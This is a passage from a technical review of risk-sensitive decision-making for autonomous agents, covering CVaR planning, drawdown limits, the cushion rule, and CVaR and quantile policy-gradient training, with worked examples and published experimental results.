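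In the plan-reversal example, the best threshold at the start is 4. An agent that reaches the choice has lost nothing yet, so its threshold is still 4. The certain loss of 4 doesn't exceed the threshold, while the gamble exceeds it by 5 with a probability of 1/6, an average excess of 0.83. The agent therefore takes the certain loss, as planned. Chow and Ghavamzadeh note that the agent doesn't need the complete history of the run, only the time, the current state and the accumulated loss. It does need a reliable record of that loss, because an agent that lost its record halfway through a month-long run could no longer follow the plan.

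The method requires a lot of computation. A running total can take any value, so the agent needs a decision rule for a continuous range of states. Finding the best starting threshold adds more work, because testing each candidate means solving a complete planning problem. Bäuerle and Ott warn that the function being minimised is generally not convex, so a simple downhill search can stop at the wrong threshold.

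They tried the method on a gambler who starts with 5 units and plays five games, each with an 80% chance of winning the amount staked. Staking everything each time maximises the mean, but it leaves the gambler with 160 about a third of the time and nothing otherwise. If only the worst 2.5% of outcomes count, the best policy is never to bet. Between these extremes, a policy can depend heavily on the chosen level, as simulations of 100,000 runs per policy showed:

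| Policy optimised for | Average final capital in the worst 42% of runs | Average final capital in the worst 25% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The worst 42% | 9.63 | 1.04 |
| The worst 25% | 8.39 | 7.36 |

The first policy does slightly better at the level it was optimised for but loses most of the starting capital at the other. An operator who optimises an agent for one level should therefore also check its results at stricter levels.

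### Applying CVaR step by step

The other remedy is to calculate CVaR at the last decision, treat the result as an ordinary loss, and repeat the calculation one step earlier. Researchers call this nested or iterated CVaR. *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2002) extended coherence to several periods and described special cases that allow this backward calculation. An agent that plans this way never reverses its plan, because each step already uses the evaluation that the agent will make later.

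In the example, when the agent reaches the choice, the gamble's value of 3 is better than the certain loss of 4. Using that value at the start gives a 40% chance of losing 10 and a 60% chance of "losing" 3, and the average of the worst half is 8.6. The agent plans to gamble and then does so. However, the true average loss in the worst half of complete runs is 9.8, so the nested figure underestimates it.

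Wang and colleagues call the iterated measure more conservative, and the difference can be large over many steps. Suppose an agent wins or loses 1 on each of 100 fair coin tosses. In the worst half of complete runs, it loses about 8 on average. The iterated measure is based on the worst half of outcomes at each toss, which is always a loss of 1, so the total is a loss of 100. The agent would have to lose every toss to lose that much, which will practically never happen.

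So nested CVaR gives consistent decisions, but its value is hard to interpret because it can be higher or lower than the average loss of the worst runs. An evaluator also can't calculate it from a list of final results, because it depends on the probabilities at every step, which nobody knows for an agent that acts on the open internet.

### A shortcut that can fail

Many researchers tried adding the risk level to the state instead of the accumulated cost, because the risk level always lies between 0 and 1 while the accumulated cost can be any size. In the plan-reversal example, the tail contains half of all runs at the start but only ten of the 60 that reach the choice, so the risk level changes from 1/2 to 1/6. The gamble loses an average of 9 in the worst sixth of its outcomes, more than the certain loss of 4, so the agent keeps to its plan and the calculation gives the correct CVaR of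 8.8.

Yinlam Chow and colleagues turned this decomposition into a planning algorithm in 2015, and many later papers built on it. Researchers believed that, with a fine enough grid of risk levels, the algorithm would find the best policy for every starting level at once. Hau, Delage and colleagues disproved this with a small example in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023). An agent starts in one of two equally likely situations. In one it gains 10. In the other it chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that gains 100 with 60% probability and loses 50 otherwise. The average return in the worst half of runs is 0 if it takes the certain option and −14 if it gambles. The algorithm gives a value of 4, which no policy can achieve.

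The error comes from the order of moves in an imaginary game. One can calculate CVaR by letting an opponent shift probability towards bad outcomes, within limits set by the risk level. The agent should commit to a policy before the opponent chooses the worst shift for that policy. If the agent takes the certain 0, the opponent puts all the probability on the situation where the agent has to choose, and the value is 0. If the agent takes the gamble, putting 40% on that situation is enough to bring the value down to −14. The algorithm instead lets the agent choose its action after seeing the shift, so the opponent has to find one shift that works against both actions. Its best option is to put 60% on the situation with the choice, where both actions are then worth 0. The other 40% goes on the gain of 10, so the algorithm calculates a value of 4.

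Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, proved that errors of this kind can make a policy look better than it is, but never worse. In a version of the example with three actions, the algorithm picks the most cautious action at a starting level of 50%, although the middle one has a better CVaR. A finer grid or a better algorithm can't fix this, because starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all lead to a level of 50% at the choice, but each requires a different action. A rule based only on the state and the current level can't be right in all three cases. Godbout and Durand advise training a separate policy for each target level.

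Hau and colleagues confirm that the decomposition gives the correct CVaR of a fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the risk level, so evaluators can still use it for that. Their criticism doesn't apply to methods that keep track of the accumulated reward, such as Bäuerle and Ott's. In *Dynamically Augmented CVaR for MDPs*, Feinberg and Ding (2022) define a new measure that the algorithm does minimise correctly, in which the opponent plays its best strategy without knowing the agent's future decisions. This measure is never higher than the ordinary CVaR of losses, so an operator who mistakes it for CVaR may set aside too little money.

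### Drawdown and the running peak

An agent needs its current total $V$ and its peak so far $M$ to apply a drawdown limit during a run. *Discrete-time portfolio optimization under maximum drawdown constraint with partial information* (De Franco, Nicolle and Pham, 2020) uses both numbers to plan investments and, for a common family of utility functions, reduces them to the ratio $V/M$. With a 20% limit, the ratio must stay between 0.8 and 1, a much smaller range to plan for than all possible totals.

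A limit that applies to each run separately can't reverse a plan the way CVaR did. If the peak is 160 and the current total is 128, a 20% drawdown limit leaves no room for further loss, whatever happened in other runs. But the limit depends on the operator keeping the old peak. If someone resets the peak to 128 at the start of a new quarter, the account can fall to 102.4, which is 36% below its true peak, without breaking the limit.

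Operators may also want to limit drawdowns on average instead of in every run. Chekhlov and colleagues call their average of one run's worst drawdowns conditional drawdown-at-risk. For drawdowns $D_1, \dots, D_N$ at $N$ readings, the CVaR formula gives it as

$$\mathrm{CDaR}_\tau = \min_s \left\{ s + \frac{1}{\tau N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \max(D_k - s,\, 0) \right\}$$

At $\tau = 1$ it is the average drawdown, and as $\tau$ shrinks it approaches the maximum. In the same notation, Goldberg and Mahmoud's conditional expected drawdown, which compares whole runs, is

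$$\mathrm{CED}_\tau = \mathrm{CVaR}_\tau\big(\max_k D_k\big)$$

The measures differ in how they treat a long decline. Suppose two runs have ten readings each. The first is 50 below its peak at one reading, the second at five, and both are at their peaks otherwise. Both have a maximum drawdown of 50, so they count equally towards conditional expected drawdown. But conditional drawdown-at-risk for the worst half of readings is 10 for the first run and 50 for the second. An operator who worries about clients leaving during a long slump needs conditional drawdown-at-risk, while an operator whose lender will act as soon as the account falls too far needs only the maximum drawdown.

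Conditional expected drawdown is a CVaR across runs, so it can lead an agent to reverse its plan in the same way. An agent that tries to minimise it must also keep track of its largest drawdown so far, because a later recovery doesn't remove that drawdown from the final score.

Drawdown measures aren't coherent. An account that never falls below an idle one can still have the larger drawdown, which violates monotonicity. Adding a fixed sum to every reading leaves the drawdown in money unchanged, so translation invariance fails too. Subadditivity does hold for drawdowns measured in money, because the combined peak of two accounts can't exceed the sum of their separate peaks. An operator can therefore add the maximum drawdowns of several agents to get an upper limit on their joint maximum drawdown, just as with CVaR.

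### Why longer runs have larger drawdowns

Even if an agent behaves the same way every day, its expected maximum drawdown grows as the run goes on. In 2004, Malik Magdon-Ismail and colleagues calculated how fast for Brownian motion, the standard model of a total that moves continuously and at random. If the total has no tendency to rise or fall, the expected maximum drawdown after time $T$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MDD}] = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\sigma\sqrt{T} \approx 1.25\,\sigma\sqrt{T}$$

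where $\sigma$ is the volatility. The constant follows from a theorem of Paul Lévy's, which implies that the drawdown of such a process behaves statistically like its distance from the starting point in either direction. The maximum drawdown therefore has the same distribution as the furthest distance that the process travels from its start. If a typical day's change is 10, the expected maximum drawdown is about 63 after 25 days and 125 after 100 days.

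An upward drift slows the growth. If the total rises by $\mu$ per unit of time on average, then for long runs

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MDD}] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}\left(0.635 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln T + \ln\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

When the agent makes money on average, each tenfold increase in length adds the same amount to the expected maximum drawdown, about $1.15\,\sigma^2/\mu$. For the strategy that Landolfi simulated, with equal drift and volatility, the formula gives a five-year expected maximum drawdown of 1.44 times the volatility, close to the simulated median of 1.37 times. If the agent loses money on average, the expected maximum drawdown eventually grows in proportion to time.

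An evaluator could compare runs of different lengths by dividing each maximum drawdown by $\sqrt{T}$, but this corrects for length only when there is no drift. The adjustment would make Landolfi's strategy look a fifth safer over five years than over one.

Brownian motion is also a poor model of an agent whose main risk is a single disaster. Suppose an agent earns steadily but has a 1% chance each day of a loss of 50 that ends the run. Its expected maximum drawdown is 4.8 for a planned run of 10 days and 31.7 for one of 100 days. This is an increase by a factor of 6.6, compared with 3.2 under the square-root rule.

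An evaluator who compares only the first 30 days of each run still has to include the runs that failed before day 30, with their losses, because excluding short runs would remove the worst ones.

### Controlling drawdown with a cushion

A drawdown limit sets a floor below the running peak. With a limit of $d$, the distance between the current total and that floor is the cushion:

$$C = V - (1 - d)M$$

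The usual way to stay within the limit is to take risks in proportion to the cushion. Suppose the total and the peak are both 100 and the limit is 20%, so the floor is 80 and the cushion is 20. If an investment can lose at most a quarter of its value in one step, the agent can invest 80, because the most it can lose is then 20. If the investment loses 10%, the total drops to 92 and the cushion to 12, and the agent can invest at most 48. Gains raise the total and the permitted investment, but a new peak also raises the floor. If the cushion reaches zero, the agent has to stop taking risks.

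Sanford Grossman and Zhongquan Zhou showed in 1993 that investing in proportion to the cushion is optimal for an investor who can trade continuously. *On Control of Drawdown* (Hsieh, 2026) notes later work by Klass and Nowicki in which this policy is no longer optimal when trading happens in separate steps. Hsieh then gives an exact rule for separate steps. An action is certain to keep the account within its drawdown limit if, and only if, its worst possible loss, including trading costs, is no larger than the cushion. The rule requires a known limit on how bad each step can be, but not the probabilities of different returns or an assumption that returns are independent.

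This rule leaves more room for risk than always investing a fixed share of the account. For a fixed share to be safe over $N$ steps, the worst loss in one step can be at most $1 - (1-d)^{1/N}$ of the account, because that loss could occur at every step. With a 20% limit, that is 1.06% per step over 21 steps and 0.09% over 252. A policy based on the cushion could risk the full 20% on the first step, since it would reduce its risk after a loss.

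Hsieh compared the best policies of both kinds on daily returns of two US funds, one of shares and one of long-term government bonds, from January 2015 to July 2026. The cushion policy had the higher estimated return at every tested limit above zero. The simulated returns came from the same 2,910 days that defined the worst case, so no simulated day could be worse than the agent had allowed for, although a day in a real market could be.

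In De Franco and colleagues' model, an asset can lose almost all its value in one step. Without a useful bound on that loss, the total investment can't exceed the cushion. In the example above, the agent could invest only 20 instead of 80. It also couldn't borrow or bet on falling prices.

More of these assumptions fail when an agent's loss arrives in one irreversible step, such as deleting a database or signing a contract. Continuous trading lets an investor reduce a position while it is losing, but an agent's operator may see no sign of trouble until the whole loss has occurred. Hsieh's rule can handle sudden losses if the operator knows their maximum size, but the maximum loss from deleting a database may be unknown. Both methods also assume that the agent can take smaller risks as its cushion shrinks. A trading agent can do this by buying fewer shares, but an agent can't sign part of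 a contract. Finally, the agent must know its true total before it acts again. If a loss is discovered three weeks late, the agent will have based its decisions in the meantime on too large a cushion.

The rule can still help decide whether to permit an action. With a cushion of 20, an agent could make a payment capped at 15 but couldn't sign a contract that might cost 30. It also couldn't have two such payments pending at once, because together they might cost 30. If an action has no known maximum loss, the operator has to limit the loss first. For example, before an agent may delete records, someone can make a backup and check that it restores properly.

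## Training agents to avoid bad outcomes

The cushion rule can stop an agent from taking a dangerous action, but only training can make the agent less likely to attempt one. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the mean return. A developer who also wants to improve the worst outcomes can train on the worst episodes alone, subtract a penalty for dangerous behaviour from the reward, or accept only policies that keep some measure of harm below a limit.

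### The CVaR policy gradient

Training on the worst episodes usually starts from the policy gradient, a standard method of trial-and-error learning. The agent's policy gives each possible action a probability, which depends on adjustable parameters (in a neural network, its weights). After a batch of $N$ episodes, the training program works out for each episode $i$ the direction $G_i$ in which to move the parameters to make that episode's actions more likely. It then moves them along a weighted sum:

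$$g_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (R_i - b)\,G_i$$

Here $R_i$ is the episode's return and $b$ is a baseline, often the average return of the batch. Episodes with returns above the baseline have positive weights, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat what it did in them.

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2015), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the corresponding update for CVaR. It takes four steps:

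1. Run $N$ episodes with the current policy.
2. Sort the returns and find the one at the edge of the worst share $\tau$. This is the estimated VaR, $\hat{v}$.
3. Discard every episode that returned more than $\hat{v}$.
4. Weight each remaining episode by how far it fell below $\hat{v}$, and update the policy.

$$g_{\text{CVaR}} = \frac{1}{\tau N}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat{v}} (R_i - \hat{v})\,G_i$$

Suppose the five lowest returns in a batch of 100 are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the developer trains on the worst 5%. The threshold is 50, so the weights are −40, −30, −20, −10 and 0. The update makes the actions in the worst four episodes less likely, with the most weight on the worst episode.

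Without the subtraction, the weights would all be positive, from 10 to 50, so the agent would become more likely to repeat its worst episodes. In ordinary training the baseline can be any constant, because the directions $G_i$ average to zero over all episodes, but they don't within the tail, since a change of policy also changes which episodes end up there. Subtracting the VaR corrects for this. Tamar and colleagues give an example in which the error from omitting the subtraction can be arbitrarily large.

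The update uses the agent's action probabilities but not the probabilities of how the environment will respond. It is slightly biased because $\hat{v}$ comes from a finite sample, but the bias shrinks as the batch grows.

Tamar and colleagues tested the method on Tetris with a 5% tail and 1,000 games per update. Clearing one, two, three or four lines at once earned 1, 4, 8 or 16 points, so waiting for a big clearance earned more but let the stack grow. The agent trained for CVaR scored higher in its worst games but lower on average than one trained in the ordinary way. It was less likely to build deep wells, the narrow gaps that can earn a high score when filled.

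### Wasted episodes and vanishing gradients

With a 5% tail, the agent learns nothing from 95 of every 100 episodes. The episode at the threshold has a weight of zero, so only four contribute to the update. Discarding the rest slows the discovery of good strategies, because an episode in which the agent finds a much better way to do the task falls outside the tail. Ido Greenberg and colleagues called this "blindness to success" in 2022.

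The gradient can also vanish. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows this in a small maze. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for reaching the goal, and an episode ends after at most 100 steps. The shortest route crosses a red square whose reward has the same average as any other step but a standard deviation of 30. Early in training, most episodes reach neither the goal nor the red square, so they all end with the same low score. If such episodes fill the tail, every score in it equals the threshold and all the weights are zero. Training with the basic CVaR gradient never produced a reasonable policy in this maze.

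Pass/fail scores cause the same problem. Suppose a language-model agent scores 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failure, and the developer trains on the worst 5% of episodes. If the agent fails 20 of 100 episodes, the worst five all score 0 and the update is zero. If it fails three, the fifth-lowest score is 1, so each failure has a weight of −1. Ordinary training with a baseline of 1 also gives each failure a weight of −1 and each success a weight of zero, so the two updates differ only in step size. With pass/fail scores, CVaR training therefore either does nothing or updates the agent in the same direction as ordinary training. It also needs a score that records severity.

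### Finding bad episodes sooner

One remedy is to make bad episodes more common in training and correct for it afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. If a hazard occurs in 1% of real runs and the developer puts it into half of the training runs, each hazardous run should count 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 times and each ordinary run 1.98 times. In Tetris, with a 1% tail and 200 games per update, the agent learned more than twice as fast with this technique. Greenberg and colleagues also steered training towards high-risk scenarios. They started with the whole distribution and gradually narrowed it to the tail, so that the agent had a signal to learn from at the start. Steering requires a simulator whose hazards the developer can control.

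In *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019) change how the agent explores. Their agent estimates the distribution of returns for each action in each situation. Before comparing actions, it moves a probability of $c/\sqrt{n}$ from the worst outcomes to the best possible outcome, where $n$ is the number of times it has tried the action and $c$ is a constant.

For example, suppose an action has returned 0 in 10% of trials and 10 in the rest, and the best possible return is 20. Its CVaR for the worst quarter is 6. With $c$ = 0.5 and only 25 trials, the adjustment moves a probability of 0.1, which removes the zeros and raises the CVaR to 10. After 2,500 trials it moves only 0.01, and the adjusted CVaR is 6.4. The agent therefore tries unfamiliar actions early and becomes cautious about them as evidence accumulates.

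In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the agent chose insulin doses after meals. Keramati and colleagues tuned the method on one simulated patient and tested it on three others. The share of learning episodes with dangerously high or low blood sugar fell from 11.2% to 4.2% in one patient, from 2.3% to 1.4% in another and from 3.3% to 1.7% in the third. The baseline agent also trained for CVaR but explored at random, so these figures measure the benefit of better exploration, not of CVaR itself.

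Trying unfamiliar actions is itself dangerous, and Keramati and colleagues recommend their method only where bad outcomes are undesirable but not catastrophic. Their agent also picks the action with the best CVaR from the current moment on, which can lead to the plan reversals described earlier. Luo and colleagues cite counterexamples in which this rule achieves neither the best CVaR for complete runs nor the best nested CVaR.

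### Starting from a competent agent

The mixture method of Luo and colleagues relies on an observation about many risky tasks, that caution matters only in some situations. A driver on an empty road can simply drive. Their policy combines an ordinary policy $\pi^n$, which maximises the mean, with an adjustable policy $\pi'$:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = w(s)\,\pi'(a \mid s) + \big(1 - w(s)\big)\,\pi^n(a \mid s)$$

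The weight $w(s)$ is the probability of using the adjustable policy $\pi'$ in situation $s$, and the CVaR gradient trains both $w$ and $\pi'$. The ordinary policy learns from all stored episodes, so the good ones are no longer wasted. It also reaches the goal often enough that the worst episodes no longer all have the same return.

In the maze, the researchers gave the agent a ready-made ordinary policy. The trained agent used the adjustable policy mainly near the start, where the safe and short routes divide, and followed the ordinary policy for most of the remaining route. In two simulated walking tasks, the robot trained with the basic CVaR gradient stayed near its starting point, while the robot using the mixture learned to walk away from a region with noisy rewards.

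The approach depends on the cautious and ordinary policies producing the same actions most of the time. It may therefore suit an office agent that needs extra care only before it deletes files or sends payments. It would be less suitable for a trading agent if every position should be smaller.

### Estimating a tail with almost no data

When the tail is very small, its average loss is very unstable because it comes from only a few extreme episodes. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, train on the worst 0.2% of outcomes, which is only four episodes out of 2,000.

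They use a result from extreme value theory. For a wide class of distributions, losses beyond a high enough threshold $u$ approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, which has a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\xi$ that measures how heavy the tail is. The method fits both numbers to the many losses above a moderate threshold and extrapolates:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(L) \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left(1 + \frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right), \qquad s = \frac{P(L>u)}{\tau}$$

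Suppose 10% of 2,000 losses exceed 100, which leaves 200 observations to fit. If $\sigma$ = 20, the estimated average loss in the worst 0.2% is about 450 with $\xi$ = 0.4 and about 940 with $\xi$ = 0.6. The estimate uses more data, but it depends heavily on the fitted value of $\xi$.

Davar and colleagues tested the method on a hedging problem in which a financial institution has sold a six-month share option and adjusts its hedge every week. The agent chose what fraction of one kind of risk to offset by buying other options. In simulations of a million price paths for each of several values, the best fraction was about 60%. Extreme-value training came closer to this than training on the raw tail average, particularly with 1,000 paths per update, when the worst 0.1% is a single path. Neither method settled on exactly the right value.

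The method finds each gradient by changing one parameter slightly and simulating another full batch. This is practical for a policy with one parameter, but a neural network with millions would require far too many simulations.

### Learning from every step

Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, start from the fact that CVaR is the average of the VaRs at every level within the tail. For agent B, with its one loss of 80 in ten episodes, the VaR is −80 at levels up to 10% and +10 from there to 20%, so the average is the CVaR of −35 found earlier. Their training objective combines the two forms:

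$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau + \omega\,\big(\text{average of } \mathrm{VaR}_\beta \text{ for } \beta \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } \tau\big)$$

Both parts have the same value, so the weight $\omega$ changes how the agent learns without changing its goal. The advantage is that an agent can learn VaRs, also called quantiles, step by step. To estimate the 10% quantile, for example, it raises its estimate by 0.1 units when an outcome is higher and lowers it by 0.9 units when an outcome is lower. These changes balance when a tenth of outcomes fall below the estimate. Good outcomes also move the estimate, so the agent learns from every step of every episode.

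Luo and Delage compared several methods on the maze, a simulated moon landing and a balancing task, with 20 episodes per update. At the 10% tail used in the maze, the basic gradient discards 18 of the 20 episodes and gives one of the other two a weight of zero, so it learns from a single episode. It failed in the maze again, while the quantile method quickly settled on the safe route. In the moon landing, the quantile method had the best CVaR and was the only one that learned to land almost always on the side without random rewards.

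Its closest rival in the maze was return capping, a 2025 method by Mead and colleagues. It counts any return above a fixed cap as equal to the cap, then trains as usual. With a cap of 50, episodes that earn 60 and 600 both count as 50, so the agent gains nothing by gambling on a very high return. The right cap is the VaR of the best possible policy, which Luo and Delage could supply in the maze but a developer with a new task wouldn't know. Return capping reached high returns but didn't always choose the safe route. Nobody has proved that the quantile part of the quantile method converges from an arbitrary starting point. However, reducing $\omega$ to zero during training leaves the basic CVaR gradient, which Tamar and colleagues proved converges under certain conditions.

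### What caution costs on average

To choose among these methods, an operator needs to know how much mean return each gives up, but the experiments provide little information about this. Tamar and colleagues plot a lower average in Tetris but don't state the size of the drop. Keramati and colleagues deliberately left out agents that maximise the mean because those agents pursue a different goal. Davar and colleagues measured how close training came to the best tail result.

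Luo and colleagues report that their mixture's return in the moon landing was comparable to that of ordinary training. But landing on the risky side only added a random reward that averaged zero, so an agent could avoid it without lowering its expected score. The balancing and walking tasks used the same kind of noise. In the maze, the safe route takes only a few extra steps, while an agent that crosses the red square once ends about 53 points below its own average in the worst tenth of runs. These tasks are good for checking whether an algorithm can find the cautious policy, but they don't measure how much reward an operator would have to give up for caution where taking risks raises the average reward.

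In one of Keramati and colleagues' tasks, an agent decides when to replace an ageing machine. At the last opportunity, replacing it costs about 10 on average, with little variation, while running it to the end costs 8 on average, with a spread of 10. If that spread is a standard deviation, the worst quarter of runs cost an average of about 21 without replacement and just over 10 with it. The best policy for CVaR is therefore to replace the machine, which raises the mean cost by 2 but roughly halves the cost of the worst runs. Their method quickly reached this policy.

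### Penalties and limits on expected cost

The simplest alternative is to keep the training algorithm and change only the reward. The developer chooses a weight $\lambda$ and subtracts $\lambda C$ from the return, where $C$ measures something unwanted, such as damage or spending. If $\lambda$ is too low, the penalty won't change the agent's behavior, and if it is too high, the agent may do nothing at all.

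With a constraint on expected cost, the developer sets a limit $d$, and the agent maximises its mean return subject to $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$. The training program then finds the penalty weight $\lambda$ itself. A common method, called Lagrangian relaxation, raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average cost is below. A limit is easier to explain to an operator, who may know how much damage is acceptable but not what penalty weight would produce it.

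The limit still applies to an average, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that does a little damage in every run from one that very rarely does a great deal, whereas a limit on CVaR can. Tamar and colleagues note that their gradient also works for this kind of constraint, with the mean as the objective. The agent then learns from all episodes through the mean, including the good ones.

### Limiting the chance of failure

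Some failures end the run, and an operator may care more about how often they happen than about their exact severity. In *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020) maximise the mean payoff while limiting the probability of ever reaching a failure state.

The agent has to update its remaining risk allowance as it goes. In one example, the limit on the total risk of failure is 60%, and the first action has a 50% chance of immediate failure. If the agent survives, it may take only a 20% risk from then on, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If it started again with a 60% allowance, the total risk would be 80%.

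Their algorithm looks ahead through possible sequences of actions, estimates the payoff and risk of each with a learned predictor, and chooses the best mixture of actions within the limit. They tested it on a robot that collects gold in mazes where traps can destroy it, with 1,000 test runs for each setting:

| Maze | Limit on destruction | Mean payoff | Runs in which the robot was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
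| Small (20 states) | 0% | 40.0 | 0% |
| Small | 10% | 46.8 | 9.4% |
| Small | 25% | 52.4 | 19.6% |
| Large (6.5 million states) | 0% | 1,270 | 0% |
| Large | 10% | 1,311 | 6.2% |
| Large | None | 1,276 | 11.0% |

In the small maze, complete safety reduces the payoff by 24% compared with the loosest limit. In the large maze, it reduces the payoff by 3% compared with the best result. These payoffs don't account for the value of a lost robot, and including it can reverse the ranking. In the small maze, the 25% limit is best if a lost robot is worth less than about 55 points, the 10% limit is best between about 55 and 72 points, and the zero limit is best above that. An operator who can put a value on the failure could therefore reach the same choices by subtracting that value from the reward.

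Removing the limit in the large maze increased losses and lowered the payoff. A perfect planner could not do worse with more freedom, so the lower payoff reflects an imperfect search. Brázdil and colleagues found that the cautious agent explored far fewer states, which can help it find a good plan sooner when risky routes aren't worthwhile.

The actual risk can exceed the set limit, because when the search finds no plan within that limit, the algorithm accepts the least risky plan it can find. An older method, run with a 10% limit in a third maze, lost the robot in 65% of runs because it was too slow to find good plans in the time allowed. The operator also has to list the failure states in advance, and the constraint treats them all as equally bad.

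### Penalising drawdown in the reward

Drawdown can enter training as a penalty at every step. Yerra and Allam (2026), in *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions*, trained a share-trading agent with this reward:

$$r_t = \lambda\,\frac{V_t - V_{t-1}}{V_0} - \alpha\left(\frac{M_t - V_t}{M_t}\right)^2$$

As before, $V_t$ is the account's value and $M_t$ its peak so far. The first term rewards gains and the second penalises the squared drawdown, so a 20% drawdown gets four times the penalty of a 10% one. The penalty applies on every day that the account is below its peak, so it grows with the length of a decline as well as its depth.

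With the values Yerra and Allam give, $\lambda$ = 0.0001 and $\alpha$ = 0.1, the drawdown penalty far outweighs the reward for gains. Take the volatile account from the first section, which went from 100 to 160, fell to 64 and recovered to 120. Its total gain of 20% adds 0.00002 to the reward. Its drawdowns of 60%, 44% and 25% subtract 0.061 in total, about 3,000 times as much. Even one day spent 2% below the peak would subtract twice what the whole gain added. An agent that maximised this formula would keep nearly all its money in cash.

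Yerra and Allam trained their agent on 30 US technology-heavy shares from 2013 to 2018 and tested it on 2019 to 2023. It gained 190% with a maximum drawdown of 42.5%. Buying all 30 shares in equal amounts and holding them gained 244% with a maximum drawdown of 36.7%. In the falling market of 2022, the agent lost 39% and the buy-and-hold portfolio lost 29%. The best policy for the stated reward would not behave this way, so either training fell far short of that policy or the program scaled the reward's two terms differently from the published formula.

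This result shows that an operator can't assume an agent will have a low drawdown just because its reward includes a drawdown term. The operator has to measure the finished agent's drawdown on new data. The result doesn't show that drawdown penalties are useless, because testing the penalty would require a second agent trained in the same way with $\alpha$ set to zero.

### From simulations to language-model agents

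Yerra and Allam's system used a language model, GPT-4o, only to score news articles for qualities such as sentiment and risk. A separate, much smaller network learned to trade. The drawdown penalty never changed the language model. The other experiments above trained controllers for games, robots, medical simulators and financial models.

The CVaR gradient would be hard to apply to a language model that acts over long runs, because the basic update doesn't separate harmful actions from harmless ones in a bad episode. If an agent takes 1,000 harmless steps and then deletes a database, the update discourages all 1,001 steps equally. The effect on the harmless steps would largely cancel out over a great many episodes, but it won't with only four informative episodes in a batch. This problem mostly doesn't arise when scoring a single answer, so making a model's individual replies safer would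 be weak evidence that the method works on month-long runs. Methods that learn from each step, such as quantile gradients, look more promising for long runs.

The number of episodes needed is another obstacle. A thousand games of Tetris per update take little time, but a thousand day-long runs would take almost three years of agent time. Even a thousand runs may be too few. If an agent leaks a customer list once in 10,000 runs, a batch of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing a leak. Extreme-value methods can't extrapolate from ordinary cost overruns to leaks, because a leak is a different kind of event rather than a larger overrun.

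In small simulations, researchers place the hazard themselves, such as a red square, so they can check whether an agent avoids it. The measurement can still go wrong. Luo and Delage left out two walking tasks that Luo had used in the 2024 study because agents could earn high returns by wandering near the start, which made it hard to say what cautious behaviour would be.

Problems with exact solutions allow a stricter check. In *Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs*, Cohen, Hebner and colleagues (2026) trained a network to invest for a risk-averse investor in a simulated market of 100 independent shares. The guaranteed sum that the investor would value as much as the network's results matched the known optimum to five significant figures. In another problem, the network that estimated future costs came close to the correct values while the network that chose actions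 stayed far from the best policy, which shows that an agent can predict its risks accurately and still act badly.

Together, the experiments give good evidence that training can reduce bad outcomes when the simulator contains them, the score reflects their severity, and episodes take few resources to run. A developer can meet the first two conditions for a known hazard by adding it to a test environment and scoring the damage. The agent will learn nothing from these training signals about a hazard that nobody has thought to include.

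## Repeated-run tests and how many runs the tail needs

Even after a developer trains an agent against known hazards, the operator needs to know how often it does damage, and how much. The usual way to find out is to run the agent many times on the same tasks. Such tests have shown that agents with similar average performance can differ greatly in consistency, but most include far too few runs to measure rare disasters.

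### Reliability metrics from reinforcement learning

Chan and colleagues, who introduced drawdown to the evaluation of reinforcement learning, proposed seven metrics. Some use the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, to measure the spread of typical results. The others use CVaR to measure the tail of bad results.

| What varies | Spread | Bad tail |
|---|---|---|
| Performance over time within one training run | Interquartile range of the changes between evaluations | CVaR of those changes, and CVaR of drawdown |
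| Separate training runs | Interquartile range across runs | CVaR of final performance |
| Episodes of a finished policy | Interquartile range of scores | CVaR of scores |

They applied the metrics to five algorithms that control simulated robots and four that play Atari games. On the robot tasks, SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training, and their medians were about the same. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every training metric, but both were relatively unreliable after training. On the Atari games, Rainbow had significantly higher median performance than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability metrics.

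Drawdown in these tests is a fall in an agent's score while it learns, which usually means training has overwritten something useful. Tessler, Merlis and Mannor (2019) used the metric this way in *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates*, after seeing an algorithm learn to balance a pole perfectly and then replace that policy with a far worse one. These falls don't measure lost money or data, and an operator who deploys a finished agent never experiences them.

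CVaR across the episodes of a finished policy is closer to what an operator needs, but without Chan and colleagues' division by the agent's median performance. They divide because algorithms can score in very different ranges even on the same task, and higher scores tend to vary more. Suppose two agents each lose 100 on average in their worst 5% of episodes, and their median gains are 1,000 and 200. The division makes the first agent look five times safer, although the operator would lose the same amount with either.

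### Succeeding on every attempt

Tests of language-model agents mostly use pass/fail scores. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

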